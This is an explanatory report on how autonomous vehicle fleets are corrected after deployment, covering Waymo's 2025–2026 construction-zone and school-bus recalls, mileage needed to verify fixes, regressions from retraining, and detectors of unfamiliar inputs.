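Waymo provides the best evidence that a fleet can reach a low level of risk even if its developers have not found every domain before deployment. Its latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, which is 82 per cent fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had. These totals include crashes in rare situations,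 whether or not the developers had foreseen them.

IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study, supports this. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower. Results varied by city, with rates 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin. The Austin figure is weak evidence because it is based on only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag.

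Both comparisons leave out freeways, and Waymo's cities get almost no snow. The human figures include drunk and distracted drivers, so they set a lower standard than a sober, attentive driver would. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so even 271 million miles are too few to draw a firm conclusion about deaths. Waymo's cars can also ask remote staff for help, so the record measures the whole service and does not show that the software handled every unfamiliar scene alone. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, adds that each software update or change in the environment could make past mileage a poorer guide to future safety.

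Developers also cannot tell from crash rates how heavy the tail is. A fleet could have a low rate because few kinds of surprise remain, or because many remain but seldom hurt anyone. To distinguish these cases, developers would need a log of surprises, including harmless ones, detailed enough to identify the first of each kind. Waymo's published comparison sorts crashes into 11 types, such as collisions at intersections, which are far too broad for a Good–Turing estimate. Koopman's figures of 100 and 100,000 kinds were illustrations, and in his slides he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution".

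## What does it take to correct a whole fleet?

The developer will discover some errors only after release and then has to correct them in every vehicle that shares the fault. The usual method is central retraining, in which the developer trains a new model on added data and installs it on the whole fleet. Ghobrial and colleagues consider this impractical for large numbers of systems. Whether they are right depends on how much of the work the developer has to repeat for each vehicle.

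### From an error to a new model

To correct the error with the construction worker in the yellow vest, the developer first has to notice that its cars miss such people. A crash or a passenger's complaint may reveal the error, but if the worker was never in the car's path, there may be no sign that anything went wrong. Errors tend to show up sooner in larger fleets. If an error causes one visible event per 5 million miles and each car drives 100 miles a day, the first event will take 500 days on average to occur in a fleet of 100 cars, and less than two weeks in a fleet of 4,000.

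Engineers then replay the car's recordings to find the cause. They need new training images if the classifier missed the worker, but new images won't help if the classifier found the worker and the planner did the wrong thing. This diagnosis takes about as long for a fleet of ten cars as for a fleet of ten thousand.

Next, the developer searches the fleet's recordings for similar scenes, and people label them. A larger fleet supplies more scenes, but the labelling effort depends only on how many the developer chooses to use. Because of catastrophic forgetting, the developer usually retrains on the old and new images together. The computation this takes depends on the size of the model and the dataset.

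The new model also needs testing for regressions, which are errors the old model did not make. With conventional software, engineers can often trace a change to the requirements it affects and concentrate their tests there. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments for the British defence laboratory Dstl, warn that this tracing may be difficult for machine learning. They suggest compensating with more testing, including rerunning the old tests. The amount of testing grows with the number of cities and sensor designs, so a developer with one type of car in one city has far less to do than a developer with the same number of cars spread over ten cities.

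The new version then needs validation, meaning evidence that it is safe enough for its intended use, and official approval where the law requires it. Only the last step, release, has to reach every vehicle individually. With an over-the-air update, the developer sends the software by radio link, and each additional car adds very little cost.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend releasing a changed system in stages, or in a limited capacity at first. This catches frequent regressions but not rare ones. If 200 of the 4,000 cars run the new version for a week, they cover 140,000 miles. A regression that causes an event every 20,000 miles would almost certainly show up, while one that causes an event every 5 million miles almost certainly would not.

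### The construction-zone recall of 2026

Waymo's recall 26E035 shows how long the steps can take. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) puts the recall at 3,871 vehicles, which is every vehicle with Waymo's fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human driver. Waymo had offered freeway rides only since November 2025, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

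On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a freeway construction zone. The same thing happened five times on 19 April. The company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing these events the next day, and restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the cars detected and responded to closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed freeway lanes by driving between the cones. The committee met on 19 May and restricted freeway driving again. On 1 June, Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information, and on 8 June it decided on a recall. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every vehicle capable of driverless operation by 29 June. It did not readmit passengers to freeways until 29 July in Phoenix, and later elsewhere, according to *Waymo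 merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*.

According to Waymo, the six April events were perception errors, because the cars did not recognise the closures. The May events are harder to classify, because Waymo told NHTSA that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. Some of the cars may therefore have recognised the zone but entered it to avoid another hazard. Waymo did not say how many events had each cause.

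Waymo's remedy improved the recognition of construction zones, which retraining a classifier can do. It also changed the software's priorities so that a construction zone counts for more against other hazards. More labelled examples of traffic cones would not have made this second change, because it concerns what a car does with a correct classification.

A third change makes the car slow down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, which limits the harm if either of the first two fails. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that a passenger, Elliot Slade, told reporters his car sped up in May among construction signs and flashing lights, with police in the distance. The new software also responds better to emergency vehicles in construction zones. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures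 better and to allow more remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere advises the car.

This domain was probably foreseeable. TNW points out that construction zones are an everyday feature of American freeways.

The remedy did not end the problem. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and three times on 9 November. The last three came three days after Waymo changed the cars' approved operating conditions to keep them away from closed lanes, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a translated Reuters report. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these 11 events. It halted freeway driving nationwide and filed another recall, 26E086, for its whole fleet. At the end of November it was still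 working on the new remedy.

### Do the vehicles have to stop?

Cars in a fleet like Waymo's do not literally have to leave operation for retraining, because the developer retrains a copy of the model on its own computers. During the freeway pause, Waymo's cars continued to drive on ordinary streets. Installing the new software on all 3,871 vehicles took 13 days, but Waymo can update its fleet faster than that. After the flooded-road incident of 20 April, every affected vehicle had new maps and tighter weather limits by the end of the same day, according to NHTSA.

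Waymo did withdraw freeway driving. Its cars were off the freeways for 37 days from 19 May, and passengers in Phoenix had no freeway rides for 71 days. A larger fleet loses more trips under such a restriction, because it applies to every car. A weaker form of the premise therefore holds: until a fleet is corrected, it must either keep making the error or avoid the conditions that cause it.

Waymo is unusually well placed to correct its fleet because it owns all the recalled cars and can update them without asking anyone. Private owners can postpone an update or keep a car where it has no signal, so several versions of the software may be on the road at once.

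In October 2018 Britain's Civil Aviation Authority warned that some Matrice 200 drones, made by the Chinese company DJI, had lost all power in flight although their batteries still showed enough charge. Some police forces grounded theirs. DJI issued new firmware, but operators had to install it on both the aircraft and the batteries. Although the fault did not involve a classifier, operators would have had to install a new classifier in much the same way, and that work grows in proportion to the number of drones.

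Underwater vehicles are even harder to update, because radio hardly penetrates seawater. A glider that surfaces to use an older satellite link may get about 2,400 bits per second. At that speed, a 100-megabyte model would take nearly four days to download, so it would probably be easier to recover the glider and update it on deck.

### How many events happen before the correction

A simple formula shows why speed matters more as a fleet grows:

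expected events = vehicles × miles per day × event rate × days until corrected

In an invented example, 4,000 vehicles each drive 100 miles a day, and the fleet has one event per 5 million miles. The correction takes 79 days, the time from Waymo's first event on 11 April to the last update on 29 June. The formula gives 6.3 events. A fleet of 40,000 would have 63 in the same time, and its developer would have to finish in about 8 days to keep the number near 6. The larger fleet's developer would notice the error sooner, but diagnosis, training and validation would take about as long as before. The increase in events with fleet size is a better argument against relying on central retraining alone than the one about withdrawal.

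Restricting the fleet's operation can shorten its exposure to the dangerous condition. If the fleet stops encountering that condition after 38 days, the expected number falls to about 3, however long retraining takes.

The actual events were more clustered than the formula implies. The 13 events in NHTSA's report fell on only three dates, whereas 13 independent events scattered at random over those 38 days would have fallen on about 11. The likely reason is that many cars with the same software met the same closures. An average can therefore hide a night when many cars fail at the same set of cones.

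### How many miles show that a correction works

If events occur independently at a rate r per mile, the probability of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). This falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/r. A developer therefore needs about 3/r event-free miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below r.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show that its self-driving fleet had a lower death rate, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

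Verifying a correction takes fewer miles when the events are less severe, but the number is still large. To show that an error now causes less than one event per 5 million miles, the developer needs 15 million event-free miles. The hypothetical fleet of 4,000 would cover them in 38 days, while 50 test cars would take more than eight years. If one event occurs, the requirement rises to about 24 million miles. In practice, the developer can therefore gather this evidence only from the fleet itself, while it carries passengers.

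The acceptable rate may also depend on the size of the fleet. Suppose a developer will tolerate one such event a year across all its cars. Doubling the fleet halves the acceptable rate per mile, so 3/r miles always equals three years of driving by the whole fleet.

Developers can shorten the work by testing the relevant situation directly. To show that cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, they need about 3,000 varied closures without a failure. They can stage many of these in simulation or on a track, and Waymo used simulation and other testing during its freeway pause. Such tests only cover the kinds of closures that developers include, and cars that pass the same cones on the same night add little independent evidence. Weeks of driving without an incident can also mislead. The events cited in Waymo's second freeway recall began on 1 October, more than three months after it resumed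 freeway driving.

### What a new model can inherit from the old one

An update should not reset the mileage to zero, because a developer that updates often could then never reach 275 million miles. A new model should not inherit the whole record either, since the developer could install a much worse one and still cite the old miles.

A middle course is to assess the old model and the change to the new one separately. The new model's event rate can exceed r only if the old model's rate already did or if the new model is worse than the old one, so the total doubt is at most the sum of the doubts about each. Suppose the old record leaves a 5 per cent doubt that the old model's rate was no higher than r, and regression tests leave a 5 per cent doubt that the new model is at least as safe. The developer can then claim 90 per cent confidence that the new model's rate is no higher than r. More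 miles on the old model would reduce only the first doubt, so this argument cannot bring the total below the 5 per cent left by the regression tests.

Regression tests therefore determine how much of the record is worth keeping. A developer can run both models on old recordings and examine the scenes where their outputs differ. But retraining can change every parameter in a network, so the developer cannot assume that any part of it still behaves as before. The recordings also contain few of the rare cases that matter most, and they cannot show how a scene would have changed if the new model had steered differently.

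### Who has to approve an update

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law generally doesn't require approval before they change a vehicle's software. Once they determine that a safety defect exists, they have five working days to report it. Waymo's board decided on its recall on 8 June, and Waymo reported it on 12 June, according to NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The letter also sets out a schedule of eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones.

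A manufacturer can file a recall before it has a remedy, as Waymo did here and after the flood. NHTSA can also investigate whether a remedy worked, and The Straits Times reports that it is now doing so with Waymo's school-bus update.

States can be stricter. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that on 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, for both testing and passenger service. Waymo may return only after the department has reviewed evidence that the company's corrections work. Waymo told CBS News that it would meanwhile continue freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

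UN Regulation 156, which applies in the European Union, Japan and elsewhere but not in the United States, requires manufacturers to have a certified system for managing software updates. Before releasing an update, a manufacturer must assess whether it affects anything the authorities approved when they licensed that type of vehicle. If it does, the manufacturer may first need an extended or new approval. If an over-the-air update fails to install, the vehicle must be able to return to the earlier version or enter a safe state.

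In February 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator tightened the rules on connected vehicles in a joint notice. Manufacturers must file over-the-air updates with the ministry before releasing them, and updates to automated driving functions that take over the driving task need the ministry's approval. An update that removes a safety defect counts as a recall. A mandatory national standard for software updates, GB 44496-2024, took effect for new vehicle types in January 2026.

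These approvals apply to a software version or a type of vehicle, so the paperwork barely grows with the fleet. But with the invented figures above, 30 extra days of waiting for approval would mean 2.4 more events, unless the fleet avoided the dangerous conditions during that time. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly argue that when a flaw is critical, leaving the old software in place may be riskier than installing an update that nobody yet knows how to certify, so developers should investigate both risks.

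## Why can a fleet-wide update fail to remove the error?

An update can reach every vehicle in a fleet without removing the error. The added training data may not match the situation in which the vehicles fail. The new model may correct some mistakes and introduce others. Or the classifier may have been right all along, in which case retraining it won't help. The best-documented case is Waymo's effort, begun in autumn 2025, to stop its cars from driving past school buses. NHTSA was still investigating a year later.

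### Training on the wrong examples

Suppose the developer tries to fix the classifier that misses people in yellow vests by retraining it on photographs of a few workers, taken on a test track at midday. The worker the car missed may have been half hidden behind a barrier at dusk. The new model gets better at recognising people in full sunlight, which the old one may already have done well enough. If the test images come from the same track, the new model will still pass its test. In effect, the added images form a second development domain, which can differ from the road just as the first one did.

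Searching the fleet's own recordings avoids staged scenes, but the search usually starts from failures that somebody noticed. The names in an archive can also mislead. *ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) simulated a series of updates to driving planners by adding recorded scenes in seven groups, each named after a scenario type in the archive. In five of the groups, fewer than 5 per cent of the training scenes were labelled with that type. In the group for picking up and dropping off passengers, all the training scenes came from car parks, while most of the test scenes showed pick-ups and drop-offs. A developer who searched such an archive for more pick-ups would therefore get scenes from car parks.

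### Better on average, wrong where the old model was right

Even with well-chosen data, retraining can make the model misclassify cases it used to get right. In the earlier fog example, the classifier labels a shape as a pedestrian if its contrast reading is above 1. Suppose half of all driving takes place in fog, and retraining on both conditions moves the threshold to 0.5. The overall error falls from 21 to 19 per cent. But in clear air, 15 per cent of the posts and shadows have readings between 0.5 and 1, and the new classifier labels them all as pedestrians, although the old one classified them correctly.

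Researchers call each such regression a negative flip, and each corrected error a positive flip. Suppose that a retrained classifier raises accuracy on 10,000 test images from 90 to 92 per cent, with these invented counts:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 8,700 | 300 | 9,000 |
| Old model wrong | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,200 | 800 | 10,000 |

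The gain of 200 images is the difference between 500 positive flips and 300 negative ones. The same gain could come from 200 positive flips and no negative ones, or from 1,000 and 800, so a reader can learn very little about regressions from the two accuracy figures. The number of negative flips also does not show how much they matter. Labelling 300 vans as lorries would probably do no harm, but missing ten children might cause harm.

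### How often new versions lose correct answers

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) made the standard measurements of this effect at Amazon, in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They compared two copies of the same network, ResNet-152, that differed only in the random values from which training on ImageNet began. Both reached 78.3 per cent accuracy, but they disagreed on 10.4 per cent of the test images. If the changes between right and wrong split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would turn 5.2 per cent of all images from right to wrong without improving accuracy. Replacing AlexNet, a much weaker network from 2012, with ResNet-152 still turned about 3 per cent of images from right to wrong.

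These rates count negative flips as a share of all test images, which would be 3 per cent in the table above. Other researchers count only the inputs that the old model got right, which would make the rate 3.3 per cent. Regressions are evidently not limited to older image classifiers. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the second measure for language models. Depending on the pair of versions, the old model had solved between 43 and 125 problems in a standard programming test, and the new one failed 10 to 17 of them.

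Li and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence for driving, although their planners receive the positions of objects directly and so involve no image classifier. They started with a planner called PlanTF, which passed 32 of 56 simulated scenarios, and put it through 12 different series of updates. The 12 final planners failed 146 times (38 per cent of the time) in scenarios that PlanTF had passed, and passed only 56 times in scenarios that it had failed.

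An average can hide such changes. Li and colleagues compared each PlanTF planner's results just after it had learned a group of scenes with its results at the end of the series, and found 116 passes lost and 117 gained. Part of this change is due to chance, as in the ImageNet experiment. Pairs of final planners that differed only in the random numbers used in training had different results on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios.

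The results also depended on the test. Six of the 12 final planners did better than the original on recorded drives, where the test measures how far a planned path departs from the one the human driver took, but all 12 did worse in simulations where the planner steered the car. A developer who approved updates using only the recordings would have released six planners that did worse than the original in simulation.

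Li and colleagues did not keep the planner's original training data for reuse. A developer normally could, so a real update should lose less performance. Training on all seven groups at once, which is closer to central retraining, recovered much of the loss. One version of PlanTF scored 0.48 this way, compared with 0.26 when it learned the groups in turn. However, the original planner scored 0.53, so the update still made it worse.

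### Methods that preserve correct answers

A developer can eliminate negative flips by keeping the old model, but that also keeps the error. The aim is to copy the old model only where it is right. Yan and colleagues do this by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = loss on the correct labels + λ · w(x) · distance between the new and old outputs

The weight w(x) is larger for training examples that the old model classified correctly, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a test with a smaller network, this method, called focal distillation, cut negative flips from 6.44 to 2.35 per cent of images, while the new model's error stayed close to 30 per cent. A simpler method gives extra weight to the examples that the old model got right but does not copy its outputs. It reduced negative flips only to 5.72 per cent, and on a collection of wildlife photographs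 it increased them from 7.8 to 11.1 per cent.

The rate fell further, to 1.70 per cent, when the old and new models were both ensembles, which average the outputs of many networks. But each ensemble had about 16 times as many parameters as the single network, which would be a heavy load for a vehicle's computer. *ELODI* (2022) therefore trains one network to imitate an ensemble.

The figure of 2.35 per cent makes focal distillation look better than it is, because in that experiment the new model trained on the same data as the old one and had nothing new to learn. A copy of the old model would have produced no negative flips. The results are much weaker when the update has to teach the model something new. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on updates that add new classes. On ImageNet, ordinary retraining produced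 negative flips on 9.15 per cent of images, and the error on the original classes rose from 25.6 to 28.4 per cent. Two forms of focal distillation reduced the flips only to 8.09 and 7.55 per cent, and *ELODI* to 7.61 per cent.

Ricci and colleagues' own method lowered the negative flip rate to 6.09 per cent with no loss of overall accuracy. During training, it adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the new classes, so the network has to learn to separate the old classes by a wider margin. The developer removes the bonus before use. The network also learns from the old model and from a new one trained in the ordinary way. Even so, about two thirds of the negative flips remained.

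Other methods act after training. *RAGFlip* (2026) cites earlier work that averages the parameters of the old and new models. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes methods that keep the old model running and, for each input, choose between the two models' answers or combine them. It is hard to know which answer to trust. Sheng and Lu looked for signs that a new version of a language model would lose an answer the old version got right. The old version's uncertainty alone did not explain which answers were lost, and the most useful sign varied with the task and the pair of versions. They showed that a system could send risky inputs back to the old model, but only as a proof of concept.

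Replaying stored examples during training can also greatly reduce the damage from an update. After one update without replay, a second planner in Li and colleagues' experiment lost 28 of its 48 passes and gained two. When training also replayed up to 512 stored scenes from each earlier group, the planner lost one pass and gained two. On a larger set of 630 scenarios, the version trained with replay scored 0.82, slightly below the original planner's 0.85.

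A classifier that retrains itself on the road can also introduce negative flips, but the developer could not check for them before they affected driving.

### Faults outside the classifier

Training on more pictures of floods might not have corrected Waymo's flooded-road fault, because the defect NHTSA describes occurs after the car has detected the water.

A better perception model can make a car drive worse, because a planner trained on the old model's outputs may misinterpret the new one's. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) compares ways to make the planner work with the new model. The developer can retrain everything downstream of the perception model from scratch, which is expensive, or adjust the existing planner. The developer can also leave the planner unchanged and insert a small "stitching" layer that converts the new outputs into a form it can use. In each case, the developer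 must test the whole system again.

### Waymo and the school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and to wait until the lights stop flashing and the arm is withdrawn. Waymo's software had a feature to keep its cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature first caused the recalled fault after the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on.

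The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then passed it while the stop arm was still out. Waymo later identified this as the first known event with this cause. According to NHTSA, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped, then drove around the front of a school bus, close to children getting off, and down its other side past the stop arm. That incident prompted the agency to open an investigation on 17 October.

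Waymo's engineers found the fault that month while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October the company decided to issue a hotfix, a correction outside the normal release schedule, and updated all the affected cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. With the hotfix, the software no longer prioritised avoiding obstruction over waiting for the bus. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the last update.

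The Austin school district soon objected that the problem had continued. In a letter published by NHTSA, the district counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that the updates were in place. In one, a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district wrote the letter on 20 November, three days after the last car received the hotfix, so some of the five may have involved cars that still had the old software.

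The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while pupils travelled to and from school. Waymo refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, and said its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses. It announced a recall on 5 December and filed the report on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the remedy. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

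In early December, the district also helped Waymo collect data by supplying seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars to a district parking lot for four hours, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said that two or three more violations followed. Parked buses in an empty lot would not represent the street, where buses pull over among traffic and children. But the later violations do not show that training on the data failed, because Waymo may not have trained a model on it by then. In a January statement quoted by FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo said that the session had covered various light patterns and conditions and that it was still reviewing the results.

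The latest violations, which FOX 7 Austin dates to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, brought the district's total to 24. Waymo said its performance had improved materially since the update. The district's counts partly support this, since they rose by only five in the eight weeks after the letter. But perhaps three of those weeks were school holidays, so the rate in term time may have fallen only from 1.5 a week to about one.

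A local police official, Travis Pickford, pointed out that about 98 per cent of people who received such a citation in the first semester did not receive a second. The comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage because its many cars count as a single offender and together drive far more than any one person.

### The remote assistant's answer

The violation of 12 January had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the federal transport accident investigator, describes a clear, dry morning on a road with two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. A school bus had stopped with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. An unoccupied Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

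The car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it illegally during the same stop. Nobody was hurt.

The car's initial response was correct, but a human misclassified the bus. A more confident classifier might have made consulting the human unnecessary, so perception may have contributed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause and is also examining other incidents in Austin, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route.

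### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the incidents reported since. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified in its investigation occurred after 17 November 2025, the date by which every affected car had the hotfix, but the agency did not say how many. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA still listed the query as open in the second half of November.

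A query does not establish that the remedy failed. The fault existed for only about three months before the remedy was complete, and the period afterwards was much longer, so most incidents could fall in the later period even if the rate per mile had dropped sharply. Waymo's reply is also inconclusive, because a pass leads to a citation only if someone records it and the police pursue it, and the months since March include the summer holidays. Still, all 519 of Austin's school buses carry cameras, so if the cars had kept passing them every week, there would probably have been citations.

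Violations most likely continued after the hotfix because it removed only one of several causes. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta since May 2025. If the first did happen in May, the August release cannot have caused it. Hafezizadeh also said some cars had not stopped for the bus at all, which does not fit a fault that made waiting cars move off too soon. Those cars may have failed to recognise the bus or its signals, but neither Waymo nor NHTSA has established this.

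In this case, a change to one part of the software exposed a fault in an existing feature, and the release spread the fault to the fleet within weeks. The company could then correct that fault quickly, but it took much longer to address the behaviour the public saw, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether it succeeded.

The school bus recall is weak evidence about domain shift in classifiers. School buses are common on American streets, and the recalled fault was in predicting what other road users would do and deciding whether to move. The best-documented later violation followed a human error. Adapting a classifier in operation would not have corrected the recalled fault or prevented that violation.

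### Koopman's doubts about retraining

Koopman concludes more generally from the robotaxi industry's recent troubles that training on an edge case might not fix it. He says the reason is still unclear, but speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which a single trained system turns sensor data into driving. Such systems seem to learn sophisticated behaviour with less engineering beforehand. But if one learns to do something wrong, its developers may have no separate rule to correct, and must work out which training examples would change the behaviour.

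The regressions that Li and colleagues measured give some reason to take the worry seriously, because they show that added data can alter a trained planner unpredictably. They do not test Koopman's explanation, since none of those planners worked end to end. The recalled school-bus fault is also a poor example of it, because Waymo's engineers traced the fault to a change in how the software made predictions and to a misplaced priority, and corrected it within weeks. End-to-end learning could have caused only the school-bus violations that the recall report does not explain.

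## What can a system do in an unfamiliar domain without learning?

A vehicle has to operate with its model's errors until the developer corrects them, and the correction may not work. The vehicle can limit the harm without changing the model if an onboard detector finds that the model has become unreliable and the vehicle then acts more cautiously. But detectors miss some unfamiliar scenes and raise alarms about many ordinary ones, and a cautious response such as stopping can itself be dangerous.

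### Signs that an input is unfamiliar

The easiest sign to obtain is the classifier's confidence in its answer. The system raises an alarm when this confidence falls below some level. In the earlier fog example, an alarm set at 88 per cent confidence would be misleading. It would sound for 48 per cent of shapes in clear air but only 42 per cent in fog, although the classifier makes more mistakes in fog. Fog moves most posts and shadows further from the decision threshold, so the classifier becomes more confident about them. This prevents more alarms than its lower confidence about pedestrians adds.

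Another sign is distance from the training data. A neural network converts an image into a list of numbers, called features, from which its last layer chooses a class. Developers can record the features of the training images and measure how far a new image's features are from them. They usually compare features rather than raw images because two photographs of one street, taken a step apart, can differ in almost every pixel. But this method cannot help with the hand-held stop sign if the classifier sees only the sign's face, because the features are the same as for a fixed sign. Sinha and colleagues note that such methods generally apply only to covariate shift.

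Disagreement between models or sensors can also reveal an unfamiliar input. A developer can train several networks on the same data from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree where the data determined the decision boundary and to differ elsewhere. Running several networks takes more computing power, and they may still agree on a wrong answer because their training data has the same gaps. Different sensors are more independent. For example, lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, might detect a person-sized moving object where the camera's classifier reports a road sign.

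Finally, a system can check the conditions directly. Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues (2021) propose this for rescue drones in *Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems*. They trained a classifier to tag video with weather conditions such as rain and snow. A drone could compare these tags with the weather in its training images, and rely less on its person detector in snow if few of those images showed snow. They left the full system for later work. A check like this gives the operator an easily understood reason, but it covers only the conditions on its list.

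### The Bristol trustworthiness score

The Bristol and Thales group has its own method, which looks for the parts that an object ought to have. Ghobrial, Hond and colleagues (2023), in *A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions*, tested it on people detected by YOLOv5, a popular network that draws a box around each object and gives it a label and a confidence. The method has five steps:

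1. YOLOv5 draws boxes around possible people, and the system keeps those above a confidence threshold.
2. Three other detectors search the same image for faces, palms and legs.
3. The system measures how far each of these parts overlaps each box, and ignores overlaps below 70 per cent.
4. It adds up the remaining overlaps to give the trustworthiness score, TS.
5. It accepts the box as a person if the score passes a second threshold.

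The formula for the score is:

TS = Σ β · a · R

Here R is the overlap for one detected part, and a is 1 if that overlap reaches the limit and 0 otherwise. The weight β lets developers count some parts more than others, but Ghobrial and colleagues set it to 1 throughout. For example, a face wholly inside the box adds 1, legs with 80 per cent overlap add 0.8, and a palm with 50 per cent overlap adds 0 because it is below the limit, so the score is 1.8.

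The score improved precision, the share of accepted boxes that contain people, by about 20 per cent on average over confidence alone. The improvement was about 40 per cent at low confidence thresholds and fell to zero at high ones, so a developer who already uses a high threshold would gain little. When the system looked only for faces, it did worse than confidence alone on the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of people found. It did better only after Ghobrial and colleagues added the legs.

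These results do not show how well the score works in a new domain. YOLOv5 was trained on COCO, one of the two image collections in the test. Ghobrial and colleagues tuned the second threshold for the best F1 score and do not mention checking it on separate images, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. They also warn that the part detectors are neural networks too and may fail in unfamiliar conditions. A worker behind a barrier, in gloves and a hood, might have no recognisable part visible.

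The trustworthiness score can reject a false detection but cannot find a person YOLOv5 has missed, which is usually the more dangerous error. To flag images with missed people, the paper uses a "suspiciousness score", the total area of the boxes below the confidence threshold. A high total suggests that the image contains something the network could not identify. The score improved precision in flagging these images by about 5 per cent on average, but a person for whom the network produces no box, even a low-confidence one, does not add to it.

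### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose that 1 scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar scenes but also raises an alarm on 5 per cent of familiar ones. A million scenes include 100 unfamiliar ones, which set off 95 alarms, and 999,900 familiar ones, which set off 49,995. The share of alarms that are real is:

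95 / (95 + 49,995) ≈ 0.2 per cent

A car that assessed one scene a second with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would raise a false alarm about every 20 seconds. For half the alarms to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent.

Combining several detectors helps a great deal if their errors are independent. If the system responds only when two such detectors agree, 3.5 per cent of its alarms are real. Requiring three to agree raises this to 41 per cent, and requiring four raises it to 93 per cent, but the system then catches only 81 per cent of unfamiliar scenes. Real detectors are rarely this independent. For example, low sun that dazzles a camera affects every network that uses its images.

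A system can also accumulate evidence over time. In the fog example, a single contrast reading of 0 is weak evidence of fog, because posts often give that reading in clear air. But if half the shapes are pedestrians, the average reading is 1 in clear air and 0 in fog. Over 100 independent shapes, that difference is about seven times the random variation in the average. A system could therefore detect an afternoon of fog quite reliably, though a clear street with no pedestrians would also average 0. This approach does not help when the unfamiliar thing is a single object that the car will reach in two seconds.

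Changes in how a system classifies one object are also a warning. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. As Abraham and colleagues recount, the car detected her six seconds before the crash and classified her first as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. It identified the need for emergency braking only 1.3 seconds before impact. Uber had disabled that braking to reduce "erratic vehicle behavior" and had not designed the system to alert the human driver. False alarms can therefore cause harm indirectly if they lead a developer to switch off the response.

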